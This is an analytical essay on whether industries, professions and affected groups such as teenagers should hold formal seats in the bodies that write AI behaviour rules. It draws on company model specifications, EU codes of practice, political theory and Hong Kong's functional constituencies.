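# Formal seats for industries, professions and affected groups in bodies that set AI behaviour standards

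## Who writes the rules for AI behaviour, and what a formal seat is

Companies, standards organisations and public authorities write documents on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave. Some cover how a chatbot should answer a question about tobacco or explosives, and others list what a company must test, record or report before putting a system on the market. The drafters are mostly company employees, members of standards committees and experts appointed by officials. Their choices affect doctors, translators, teenagers and many other people who took no part in the drafting.

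A formal seat is a place in a rule-making body that the body's own rules reserve for a named group, with or without a vote. Legislatures, professional boards, labour councils and certification schemes have long had such seats. Some belong to industries or professions, and others to affected groups, meaning people with interests at stake in a rule, whether or not they buy, build or use the product. Whether AI rule-makers should adopt formal seats depends partly on who makes the rules now, which varies widely between kinds of document.

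### Company model specifications

A model specification is a developer's document stating how it intends its AI model to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, count these two companies as the only ones that publish a stand-alone specification and use it in training. They exclude Meta's acceptable-use policy, Google's app guidelines and the system prompts that Elon Musk's company xAI uses, which are the standing text a model receives before a user types anything. McMullan and Frazier argue that because a specification shapes both the training data and the grading of answers, an edit to it affects everything a later model learns.

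The Model Spec includes an example of such a rule. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan, and it violates the rule if it first makes the user justify the venture on ethical grounds. Various people, from lung specialists to shopkeepers, would probably want a say in that rule.

OpenAI staff decide what goes into the company's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process in which any employee can comment or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It mentions no outside group among the approvers. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and many more in research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications teams have given input. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional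 efforts to gather public input, and OpenAI credits them with many changes since the first version in 2024.

OpenAI also sorts the contents into hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and defaults, which they can. This matters for seats because a hospital can change a default it dislikes with an instruction, but has to persuade OpenAI to change a hard rule.

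The document changes often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified the principles for relational interactions with teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Teenagers are clearly an affected group. Under the process OpenAI described in March, its own staff have the final say on such changes.

Anthropic published its current constitution on 21 January 2026. One of its rules, which Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, gives as an example, is that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. The title page of the document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), *Claude’s Constitution*, lists five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers without naming them. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution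 changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. The political theorist Hélène Landemore is less impressed: Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes a small internal team with a handful of outside experts, and wants Anthropic to open the next revision to the people who use the model. That is an advocate's description, but it fits the title page. (Both companies have also run or funded exercises that asked members of the public for their views.)

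Anthropic kept asking for comments on Claude's constitution after publishing it. In April 2026 Rabbi Mois Navon wrote *Claude's Constitution – A Jewish Ethical Critique* (Navon, 2026), in which he explains that Anthropic had requested the feedback. The company was free to accept or reject it.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should be and behave, and says all other training and instructions should agree with it. Nobody outside the company has comparable authority. McMullan and Frazier, crediting Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed, point out that no independent body settles disputes about what the documents mean.

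McMullan and Frazier think a US law that dictated the values in a model specification would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government could still require companies to publish their specifications, and it could refuse to buy models whose specifications it dislikes. Both documents also tell models to be careful with legal and medical advice. McMullan and Frazier think such provisions look more like product instructions than opinions, so courts might let legislators regulate them more freely. No court has decided such cases. If their argument holds, legislators could most easily regulate the parts of a specification in which lawyers and doctors have the clearest professional interest.

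### European standards and codes of practice

In the European Union, a public authority can have the final say over a standard. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is running. A harmonised standard on oversight has to turn that requirement into specifications that engineers can build to and inspectors can check. Committees of the standards organisations, with delegates from national standards bodies, draft and revise the text, and the Commission decides whether to cite it. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove in some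 other way that it complies with the law.

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The experts took comments from companies, academics and civil society groups over several rounds. Companies choose whether to sign the code. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives assess whether it is adequate, and the AI Office can prompt a revision.

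Measure 7.1 of the code directly concerns the company documents. As Chan explains, signatories must describe to the AI Office the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. The duty covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Chan reads it as requiring detail wherever detail affects that risk. For example, a company that bars help with bomb-making should say whether the model may still give general information about bombs. This is one researcher's careful interpretation of an ambiguous text. Even on Chan's reading, a company that must write its rules down for the regulator can still choose most of their content. Companies that have not signed also face some pressure, because the Commission uses the code as a benchmark for them.

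### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest set of rules and the one whose authorship is least settled. President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. Under the first layer, companies should make sure their models do not hack into technical systems. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry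 self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws or regulations.

Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

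It is unclear who will draft those standards. The passages of the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* place the commitment on the signatories and name no other drafter. Each company may write its own standards, which would fit the word "internal" and a line of the accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write a common text. In either case the companies would be the drafters, and none of the four layers reserves a place for a profession, a union or the users of the models.

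In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator. Developers would submit models to it for testing before release, and passing would eventually become a condition of deployment in the United States. In Stanger (2026), *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger prefers this plan to this year's improvised interventions but doubts that an overseer can restrain the industry that sets it up. Anyone setting up such a body would have to consider from the start who gets a seat on it.

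### Six features of a seat

Seats vary widely, mostly in six features. The most basic is which group holds the seat, because a seat cannot exist without a named group. "Nurses" counts as a named group, but "people with relevant experience" does not, because the body can decide each time whom it means.

Formal seats also differ in who picks the holder. Nurses might elect one of their own, a nursing association might appoint someone, or the rule-making body might choose a nurse it likes. A nurse who owes the seat to the body has less reason to challenge it.

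The holder of a seat may be bound by the group's instructions or free to use their own judgement. A holder bound by instructions conveys the group's position faithfully and risks dismissal for departing from it, which makes bargaining slow. One who is free to use their own judgement can trade one point for another, but can also end up taking positions the group doesn't share.

A vote counts towards the result, while a veto allows its holder to block a decision alone. A group with one vote in twenty loses whenever the other nineteen members agree, so the main benefit of its seat may be the chance to speak. In a body that works by consensus, every member has something close to a veto, even if the rules don't call it one.

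Last, somebody has to pay for participation. Drafting takes months of meetings and reading. A large company can assign an engineer to it, while a patients' charity may have nobody to spare. If the rule-making body covers the cost, poorer groups can attend, but they come to depend on its money. Stanger similarly argues that universities cannot govern AI laboratories independently because they rely on those laboratories for computing power and research credits.

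The same six features separate a seat from three other ways of getting a view across.

| Feature | Formal seat | Consultation | Expert advice | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which group holds the place | A group that the rules name | None | None; the adviser is there for what they know | None; the group works from outside |
| Who picks the person | The group, the body or a third party | The body, or anyone who answers an open call | The body | The group or its client |
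| Bound by instructions | Sometimes | Not by the body's rules | Not by any group | Usually |
| Vote | Sometimes | No | Rarely | No |
| Veto | Occasionally | No | No | No |
| Who pays | The group, the body or the state | Usually the respondent | Usually the body | The group or its client |

The quickest way to tell a formal seat from a consultation is to ask how the body could exclude the participant. It can end a consultation by not holding another one, but to remove a seat it has to change its rules, and people will notice.

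### Hard cases

If an AI company hires a doctor to help write its rules on medical advice, the medical profession still has no seat, even if the doctor knows more medicine than anyone else there and approves the final text. The company chose the doctor, pays the salary, gives the instructions and could fill the post with a lawyer next year. If the company's rules required one of the approvers to be a practising physician, the profession would have a seat, though a weak one while the company chose the physician. The seat would be much stronger if a medical association made the choice, and the company would have given up some control over its own document.

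A union observer who attends every meeting but has no vote still holds a seat if the rules guarantee the place. The observer sees drafts early, can object while the text is still easy to change, and can tell the union's members what happened. If the chair instead invites the union one meeting at a time, the union is being consulted and does not hold a seat.

By this measure, Navon and the experts Anthropic consulted did not hold seats, however influential their comments were. The Claude models credited on the title page did not hold seats either, because credit for past work does not guarantee a future role. The external auditors under the White House accord also do not hold seats, because each company hires its own and their job is to check whether controls work after someone else has written the standard. The independent board committee is a closer call because the accord reserves its work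 for a defined set of people. But its members are directors who owe their duties to the company, so they do not represent a group outside it.

Professional boards often have a public member, whom the rules define as someone from outside the profession. The public has no association that could choose or dismiss this member, so they do not represent any particular group. It still seems best to count the place as a seat, because the board cannot give it to another insider.

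A formal seat gives its holder no more power than the body itself has. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review the company's decisions about content. Stanger recounts that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Teachers or journalists with reserved seats on the board could not have stopped him, even with votes and a veto, because the board did not make the rules. For a company's model specification, the body that counts is the group of staff who approve the text.

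### Three tests

Responsiveness, capture and legitimacy are three tests that help to judge whether a seat does any good. Responsiveness is the degree to which decisions follow the wishes or interests of the people the seat represents. Capture is the steering of a rule-making body towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public it should serve. Legitimacy is a body's rightful claim to make rules, or people's belief that it has one. These tests can conflict. Where a body regulates a profession, a seat that makes the body highly responsive to that profession may also allow the profession to capture it.

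## The arguments for giving groups seats

People who favour formal seats give four main reasons: groups know things drafters don't, people affected by a rule have a claim to help make it, groups stick to rules they have bargained over, and members of a group raise concerns other people miss. Advocates often treat these reasons as one, but the reasons support seats for different groups, with different powers. For example, a seat meant to supply information does not need a vote, but one meant to win a group's agreement is worth little to the group unless the group can withhold that agreement.

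### Knowledge

The argument from knowledge runs as follows.

1. Some people know things about a rule's effects that its drafters do not.
2. Drafters cannot easily learn these things unless such people have a regular place in the drafting.
3. Drafters who learn them write better rules.
4. Therefore such people should have seats.

Drafters have gaps in their knowledge. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people in different positions in a society learn different things about it. For example, when people with disabilities describe how their surroundings are built for a certain kind of body, other people start to see those surroundings differently. Young accepts that disadvantaged people, too, can overstate a problem, mistake its cause or blame the wrong people.

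It is harder to show that drafters need to give anyone a seat to learn such things. A drafter would probably learn more about how patients misread advice on doses from a survey of a thousand pharmacists than from one pharmacist on a committee. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, concedes that right-handed people can learn a lot about left-handed people's needs from reading, conversation and living with them. Anthropic got Rabbi Navon's critique of its constitution simply by asking for comments. When drafters know what to ask, consultation may well be enough, and it costs less.

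Drafters don't always know what to ask in a consultation, and they keep changing the text after it closes. A pharmacist on the committee can object to a new sentence as soon as someone proposes it. The other members can question the pharmacist, which they can't do with a survey response. Young thinks this kind of exchange improves the arguments, because people who have to persuade others with different interests must explain why a proposal is fair, not just say that they want it.

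Better rules also depend on what the seat-holders choose to share. Insiders on professional boards supply information, but a profession has reasons to keep quiet about its failings and to exaggerate the dangers of cheaper competitors. The seat-holders' knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for a right to see and comment on drafts than for a right to vote.

### Affectedness

According to an old maxim, whatever touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law. Political theorists now discuss a close relative of the maxim, the all-affected principle, which supports seats in this way:

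1. A rule affects important interests of people outside the body that writes it.
2. People should be able to influence decisions that affect their important interests.
3. A seat is a suitable way to give them that influence.
4. Therefore affected groups should have seats.

Rules for AI behaviour plainly affect outsiders. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, appeal to autonomy to justify giving outsiders influence. They argue that people should direct their own lives, or at least share in making the collective decisions that shape them.

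Many theorists apply the principle to companies and charities as well as governments. Fung and Gray recount an example from Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, who studied the Gates Foundation's support for AIDS treatment in Botswana, worth about $100 million. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality increased and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics think the high pay in AIDS work drew health workers away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that the foundation should have given the people it was helping some influence even if it had done only good, because it is disrespectful to decide what is good for people without including them. A company that writes rules to protect its users is open to the same complaint.

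Other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume doubt that being affected by a decision is enough to justify a say in it. Anna Stilz points out that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being democracies. Laura Valentini thinks that decision-makers should nearly always take affected interests into account, but that this does not settle who should decide. An AI company could similarly promise to consider teenagers' interests but write the rules itself. Its argument is more convincing when users can easily leave. Sean Gray argues that people's influence should depend on how much power others have over them, so that they can defend themselves against domination. By that standard, a pupil whose school requires a particular chatbot has a stronger claim than an adult who can switch to another one.

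It is also hard to decide who is affected. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, that a body cannot choose its participants by asking whom its decisions actually affect. The answer depends on what the body decides, which in turn depends on who takes part. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means almost everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that the principle then cannot set the boundaries of a decision-making group, as its supporters wanted it to. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) denies that limiting the principle to people who are actually affected is incoherent, and defends a version that does so.

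A model specification written in San Francisco shapes conversations in Lagos and Lima, so AI companies face the practical problem that no committee can have a seat for everyone affected.

One way to shorten the list is to count only the people a rule binds. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties in even the best version of this test, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle. For AI rules, the test would also have the odd result of giving seats to the companies that must follow a safety standard but not to the patients it protects.

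Considering how much a rule affects people seems more promising. Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote by their stake in the decision. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal, but pass if votes are weighted, so each person gets their way on what matters most to them. Angell and Huseby answer the worry that rich people would gain extra votes through their investments by saying that the money at stake does not measure the strength of an interest. A few poor people about to lose a site important to their traditional way of life might have a stronger claim than a billionaire with a factory to build.

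Someone still has to measure the stakes, and Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, warns that people will exaggerate theirs if a body simply asks them. The paper defends equal votes in a general legislature on the ground that stakes roughly even out over many different issues. That may not happen in a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. A committee that writes rules only for medical chatbots looks more like a water board than a parliament, so an argument based on who is affected gives little reason to grant every seat an equal vote.

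Under Mansbridge's simpler test, a group should have a voice when its perspective is relevant to the decision. A 1974 US law required the boards of more than 200 health-planning agencies to include consumers who broadly represented the local population. Two critics, James Morone and Theodore Marmor, asked whether left-handers and redheads should have places too. Mansbridge answers that left-handers should have a voice in decisions such as the design of surgical instruments. By this test, a body has to reconsider its list of seats whenever it takes on a new subject.

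### Cole's case for representation by function

G. D. H. Cole, an English political theorist, thought that elected parliaments had the wrong kind of representative. He was a guild socialist, one of a group who wanted to apply some principles of the medieval guilds to modern industry (Cole, *Guild Socialism*, 1922).

Cole's *An Introduction to Social Theory* (1920) argues that nobody can represent another person as a whole, because each person has a will of their own. A representative can only stand for a definite purpose that a group of people share, and the vaguer the purpose, the worse the representation. Parliament claims to represent all citizens in everything and so, according to Cole, usually "represents none of them in anything". Cole wanted a separate representative body for each main function of society, so that a voter could choose one person for their views on work and another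 for their views on schools.

Cole also thought that general bodies should deal with matters that affect everyone in much the same way, and that occupational bodies should have a role where a matter affects a trade differently. Coal mining, for example, affects everybody who needs coal, but it affects miners in a different way and to a different degree. This distinction usefully refines the all-affected principle by taking into account the kind of effect as well as its size.

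Cole's argument fits a model specification badly. A nurse with a seat among the staff who approve OpenAI's Model Spec would vote on how the model should handle requests for tobacco companies' business plans and instructions for explosives, as well as medical advice. The nurse would have no clear purpose to represent on most of those subjects. Cole's reasoning favours a separate panel for medical rules, where nurses and doctors speak only about medicine. But such a narrow panel has the problem of unequal stakes that Goodin describes. Someone also has to settle disputes between panels, and Cole admits that no functional body can do this, since none should judge its own case.

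### Agreement

Some supporters of seats care less about who deserves a say than about whether a rule will work.

1. Some rules achieve little unless particular groups co-operate.
2. Groups co-operate more readily with rules they have bargained over.
3. Serious bargaining requires a guaranteed place in the rule-making body.
4. Therefore the groups whose co-operation a rule needs should have seats.

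Some AI documents need more co-operation than others. The European code of practice depends on companies' willingness to sign it, whereas OpenAI can change what its model tells patients without any doctor's co-operation. Doctors could warn patients against the model, but they could not stop the change.

One argument for seats is that bargaining makes groups more co-operative. Young suggests that groups usually refuse to co-operate because they believe others have ignored their needs or kept them off the agenda. Young also thinks that majority decisions can be legitimate if the losers have reason to believe they had a chance to influence the outcome. Both claims are plausible, but neither measures how much difference a seat makes. A group that bargains well also gets a rule that is easier to obey, and it might have obeyed such a rule without any bargaining, in which case the public gets better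 compliance but a weaker rule.

Bargaining can also make a conflict more visible without resolving it. Young notes that workers and firms sometimes disagree because higher wages mean lower profits, and that discussion cannot remove this conflict.

This argument's most troubling feature is that it rewards the power to obstruct. Fung and Gray summarise Thomas Christiano's point that the side with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power. A low-paid worker may need a restaurant job to pay the rent, while the restaurant can hire someone else. Likewise, a developer that can leave a voluntary code can demand concessions, but a lonely teenager who relies on the developer's chatbot has nothing comparable to withhold.

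Guaranteed seats can correct part of this imbalance if the weaker side gets them too. But the weaker side would then be given a seat out of fairness rather than because its co-operation is needed.

### Groups that nobody has organised

A body can only bargain with a group that has someone to represent it. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many large groups have nobody. Suppose a rule would cost five AI developers $20 million each and benefit ten million users by $20 each. The users would gain $200 million, twice what the developers would lose. Yet each developer has good reason to pay for lawyers and lobbyists, while a user has little reason to spend a weekend campaigning for $20, since users get the benefit whether they help or not. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake therefore organise more easily than large groups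 whose members each have little.

Large groups can overcome the problem by offering members something outsiders cannot get. A medical association may provide a journal, training or legal help, then use the membership fees to campaign. Chatbot users have few comparable reasons to join an association. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Samuel Bagg cites a wide range of evidence, especially from American political scientists, on the influence of well-funded, organised minorities. A rule-making body that gives seats to whichever associations already exist will probably repeat that pattern.

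Joshua Cohen and Rogers (1995) reply in *Associations and Democracy* that the existing set of associations can be changed. They want to strengthen associations such as unions, neighbourhood groups, parent-teacher organisations and environmental groups, so that these can represent citizens' interests to the state and help carry out its policies. Political theorists had already debated this proposal at a workshop in 1992. Applied to AI, the proposal might mean paying for a users' association to hire staff and hold elections before giving it a seat.

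Other contributors to the book discuss the proposal's drawbacks at length. An association with an official role may lose its independence and become a means of controlling its members. It may claim that it alone speaks for a group when many in the group disagree with it. And if people take part in politics mainly as members of separate groups, they may lose interest in what they share. Still, the strongest version of Olson's objection fails, because unorganised people can be organised, although somebody has to spend money and time on it, probably for years.

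### Presence

A child psychologist may know a great deal about teenagers, but is not one. The argument from presence concerns this difference.

1. Members of a group notice and press concerns that even sympathetic outsiders miss.
2. Some of those concerns come up only while a body is at work, too late for anyone to ask the group about them.
3. A member of the group shares enough experience with the others to speak for them.
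4. Therefore the group's seat should go to one of its own members.

Mansbridge gives an example of a representative noticing something that others might have missed. In 1993 Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent for the United Daughters of the Confederacy. The design featured the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate, objected and changed enough senators' minds to defeat the amendment. Mansbridge believes it would otherwise have passed unnoticed. The flag had not been a political issue in Moseley-Braun's home state, so voters there would hardly have mentioned it in a survey.

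Mansbridge argues that having members of a group present helps most when an issue is so new that parties and candidates have no settled positions on it. Mansbridge's later essay, *Contingent Yes Revisited*, gives another example, the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress, whose new ideas depended on several Black women being there and talking to one another.

Distrust is the other main condition. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, a supporter of the proposed Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution, offered its campaigners a different wording, modelled on an existing amendment about equal protection. They rejected it as too weak. They also distrusted Bayh, all the more because one of his young male staff had reportedly called them hysterical. Mansbridge thinks a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the states would very probably have ratified the amendment with Bayh's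 clearer wording, though this is informed speculation about one case and can't be tested.

According to Mansbridge, Claudine Gay found that African Americans were more likely to contact a representative who was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no similar effect. Having a representative from their own group seems to improve communication for some groups more than others, depending on how much distrust there is.

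Giving members of a group seats doesn't guarantee that they will advocate for it. Irene Diamond studied women in the New Hampshire legislature in the 1970s, when it had the highest share of women of any state. Most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. The legislature paid its members $200 a year and elections were not very competitive, so it attracted many older homemakers who had little interest in a political career. How a body pays and selects its members can matter as much as which group they come from.

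The most familiar objection to the premise about shared experience is that groups disagree internally, and a seat for "women" can easily become a seat for the best-placed women. A 16-member Illinois commission had one Black woman on it when it debated a law that moved the burden of proof on consent in rape cases to the accused. Mansbridge notes that Black women had particular reasons to be wary of the change, including police racism and the history of lynching, and that it is unclear how far the commission discussed those reasons.

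Young offers a reply in *Representação política, identidade e minorias* (2006), a Portuguese translation of another chapter from the same book. The chapter distinguishes people's interests and opinions from their perspective, meaning the experience and questions they bring to a discussion because of their position in society. A seat can represent a group's shared perspective even when its members disagree. Two wheelchair users, for example, may want opposite policies on AI, but both are likely to ask whether someone who cannot use their hands can operate the system.

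This reply works better for discussion than for voting, because a vote requires an opinion. It also supports giving a group more than one seat. Mansbridge accepts that in theory one person can bring a perspective into a discussion. In practice, a lone member may be afraid to speak or fail to convince others that the concern is widespread, and can attend only one subcommittee at a time. Several members can also show the rest of the body where people in their group disagree among themselves.

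### Who may speak for a group

Even a person with the right experience may have no mandate. Anyone can claim to speak for patients or parents, and a rule-making body may prefer whichever spokesperson causes the least trouble. Mansbridge adds that people may too readily trust a representative who resembles them and stop checking what the representative does.

A properly designed seat protects a group better than an open meeting does against people who speak for it without being chosen. Young cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who observed that in an assembly of a few hundred people, a handful do most of the talking while the others listen. The others have not chosen these speakers, whereas formal representation at least makes public who may speak for whom, and can require representatives to answer to the people they represent. Young argues that representatives need not think exactly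 as the group does but must keep a real connection with it, from when the group authorises them to when it holds them to account.

A seat has these advantages only if the group can choose and remove its holder. Someone the body picks may have the right experience but cannot agree to anything on the group's behalf.

### Seats for companion chatbots

Suppose a body is writing rules for teenagers' use of companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. It must decide, among other things, whether a chatbot may play a romantic partner, how it should respond to talk of suicide and check a user's age, and whether it should ever alert a parent. Many groups could ask for a seat, and the strength of each group's claim depends on which argument for seats is used.

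| Claimant | Knowledge | Affectedness | Agreement | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage users | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Gay or autistic teenagers | Strong | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Parents | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Child psychologists | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Crisis-line staff | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Chatbot companies | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
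| App stores | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Adult users | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

If the seats are meant to bring in knowledge, the body should start with psychologists, crisis-line staff, the companies and teenage users. The companies know how long users stay and when they leave, and crisis-line staff know which replies keep a frightened caller talking. The body could probably learn most of what the psychologists know by commissioning a report. The companies' internal data would be harder to get, whether or not the companies had a seat.

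Giving seats to every affected group produces a longer list. It includes teenagers and parents, but also adult users, who might have to prove their age, and the companies, whose income is at stake. Weighting claims by how much is at stake in a person's life would put teenagers well ahead of adults who face a minor inconvenience.

To secure agreement, the body would turn to the companies, the app stores that could enforce age limits, and the crisis lines. A rule that sends suicidal users to a crisis line fails if nobody there has time to answer. Parents have some claim to a seat because they can ignore or undermine a rule at home. Teenagers have a little power to evade the rules but no organisation that could promise their compliance, so a body designed only to secure agreement could easily have no teenagers on it.

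Affected groups have a strong claim to take part in drafting the standards, especially those whose experience the other drafters are least likely to share. A gay teenager might see at once that an alert to parents could reveal something the user had told nobody else. An autistic teenager might explain why a chatbot's sudden change of tone is distressing. Parents have a weaker claim here because many of the drafters will be parents themselves.

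Mansbridge suggests three questions for deciding whether a group is a good candidate for this kind of seat. Has the usual selection process left the group out? Do its members think they can represent themselves? Have more powerful groups ever deliberately kept them from doing so? For teenagers, the answer to the first is clearly yes, since companies and committees rarely employ them as drafters. Many teenagers would say yes to the second. The third is debatable, because the law excludes teenagers from voting mainly on grounds of maturity, and people disagree about whether that is a good reason or a prejudice.

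It is also unclear who would choose the teenage members. A company's own youth panel would have little independence, and a national union of school students would leave out those who have dropped out of school. A member chosen at fifteen would be an adult within three years. Parents might not be good substitutes, because the two groups could want opposite rules on whether a chatbot should tell a parent a teenager's secrets.

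## Responsiveness: what Hong Kong's functional constituencies show

Deciding who should choose a group's representative is as hard for an industry as it is for teenagers. Hong Kong has tried many answers since 1985, when it began reserving seats in its legislature, the Legislative Council, for industries and professions. Each seat belongs to a functional constituency, an electorate defined by occupation or economic sector rather than residence. Hong Kong is useful for studying responsiveness because researchers and journalists have examined how the holders of these seats behave.

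### Responsive to whom?

The holder of a reserved seat might be expected to follow the wishes or interests of the electors who fill it, everyone who works in the sector, or the general public.

In 2025, 120 organisations made up the electorate of Hong Kong's insurance constituency. The sector had about 100,000 workers a decade earlier, and the public includes everyone who buys a policy. A member who supported a cap on agents' commissions might please the companies, anger the agents and save customers a little money.

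A seat for translators on a body that writes AI rules would raise the same problem. Translation agencies might welcome a model that drafts contracts in forty languages, while freelance translators might fear for their income. A patient reading a translated consent form would mostly want it to be accurate.

Responsiveness is difficult to measure directly. Researchers can count how often members attend and vote, and compare what members ask for with what people in the sector want. But a member can ask for something for years without changing any decisions.

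### How the seats work

Before 1985 the government appointed every legislator, often from the business and professional elites (Loh 2006). Christine Loh, a former legislator, edited that book, *Functional Constituencies*, for Civic Exchange, a think tank she had founded. She is openly hostile to the system and calls it a relic of imperialism, so her judgements need more caution than her figures.

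The colonial government's reason for creating the seats resembled the argument from knowledge. In a 1984 White Paper, it said it hoped that members with specialised knowledge would help the council understand how new laws would affect people, according to *Functional constituency members in Hong Kong's Legislative Council* (Cheung, Ho and colleagues, 2015). It planned for organisations to vote in economic and social constituencies, and for individuals with recognised qualifications to vote in professional ones.

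Hong Kong still has both kinds. The Electoral Affairs Commission (2026), which runs the elections, lists nine constituencies where the voters are individuals and 19 where they are organisations, known as corporate electors. The law names some organisations directly. Others qualify because they hold a particular licence or belong to a specified association, and some must have operated for three years before they can register. A corporate elector appoints a person to cast its vote, and nobody can do this for more than one organisation.

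Corporate voting gives private associations some control over the electorate, since admitting a new member may also create a new voter. It also makes it hard to tell who is really voting. China Brief's *Functional Constituencies And Hong Kong's Legco Elections* (2004) pointed out that a conglomerate could control several votes through its subsidiaries. The limit of one vote per representative would not prevent this, because the conglomerate could send a different employee for each subsidiary.

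Britain and China disagreed about these electorates before the 1997 handover. China proposed a constituency for kaifong associations, which are neighbourhood welfare groups. British officials objected that there were only about 50 such associations and that they were not important economic or professional groups (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993). The officials also thought China's proposals did too little about corporate voting and very small constituencies.

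In 1995 the last British governor, Chris Patten, replaced corporate votes with individual ones and created nine functional seats whose electorates covered most working adults, a combined 2.7 million potential voters. China rejected the change, and the legislature elected under it lasted less than two years. The new government made the electorates much smaller again for the 1998 election.

### Who can vote

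By 2008 the electorates ranged from 140 in finance to 90,693 in education, according to the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of No. of Electors*. In contested constituencies, votes cast ranged from 112 in insurance to 52,894 in education, according to the Commission's *Results of General Election*. One of the three insurance candidates received no votes.

In some sectors, few workers could vote. Sang Young, a security engineer who belonged to a group campaigning for universal suffrage, compared the register with an industry survey before the 2016 election. Only 5,650 of 82,973 people in information technology (IT), or 7 per cent, were eligible to vote in the IT constituency. Insurance had 128 electors, about 0.1 per cent of its workforce. Individuals probably cast most of the IT votes, since they made up 5,392 of the constituency's 5,749 electors in 2008, although Sang Young writes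 that companies did.

Beijing overhauled the electoral system in 2021. The council previously had 70 seats, half of them geographical and half functional, according to the South China Morning Post. It now has 90: 20 geographical, 30 functional and 40 filled by an Election Committee of about 1,500 people. The committee's members also nominate candidates for every seat, and officials vet the candidates so that only "patriots" can stand.

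The overhaul also removed individual voters from several functional constituencies. The IT constituency became Technology and Innovation, where only organisations can vote. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies* lists 71 electors for it in 2025, the fewest of any functional constituency. Catering had 7,797 electors in 2012, according to the Registration and Electoral Office's *The numbers of registered electors of various functional constituencies*, but 136 in 2025. The table compares some 2008 electorates with those of December 2025 and includes the winners' votes from the Electoral Affairs Commission's *Results of Election*.

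| Constituency | Electors in 2008 | Electors in 2025 | Who votes in 2025 | Winner's votes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 90,693 | 74,987 | Individuals | 13,759 |
| Legal | 6,111 | 6,348 | Individuals | 1,543 |
| Catering | 8,149 | 136 | Organisations | 101 |
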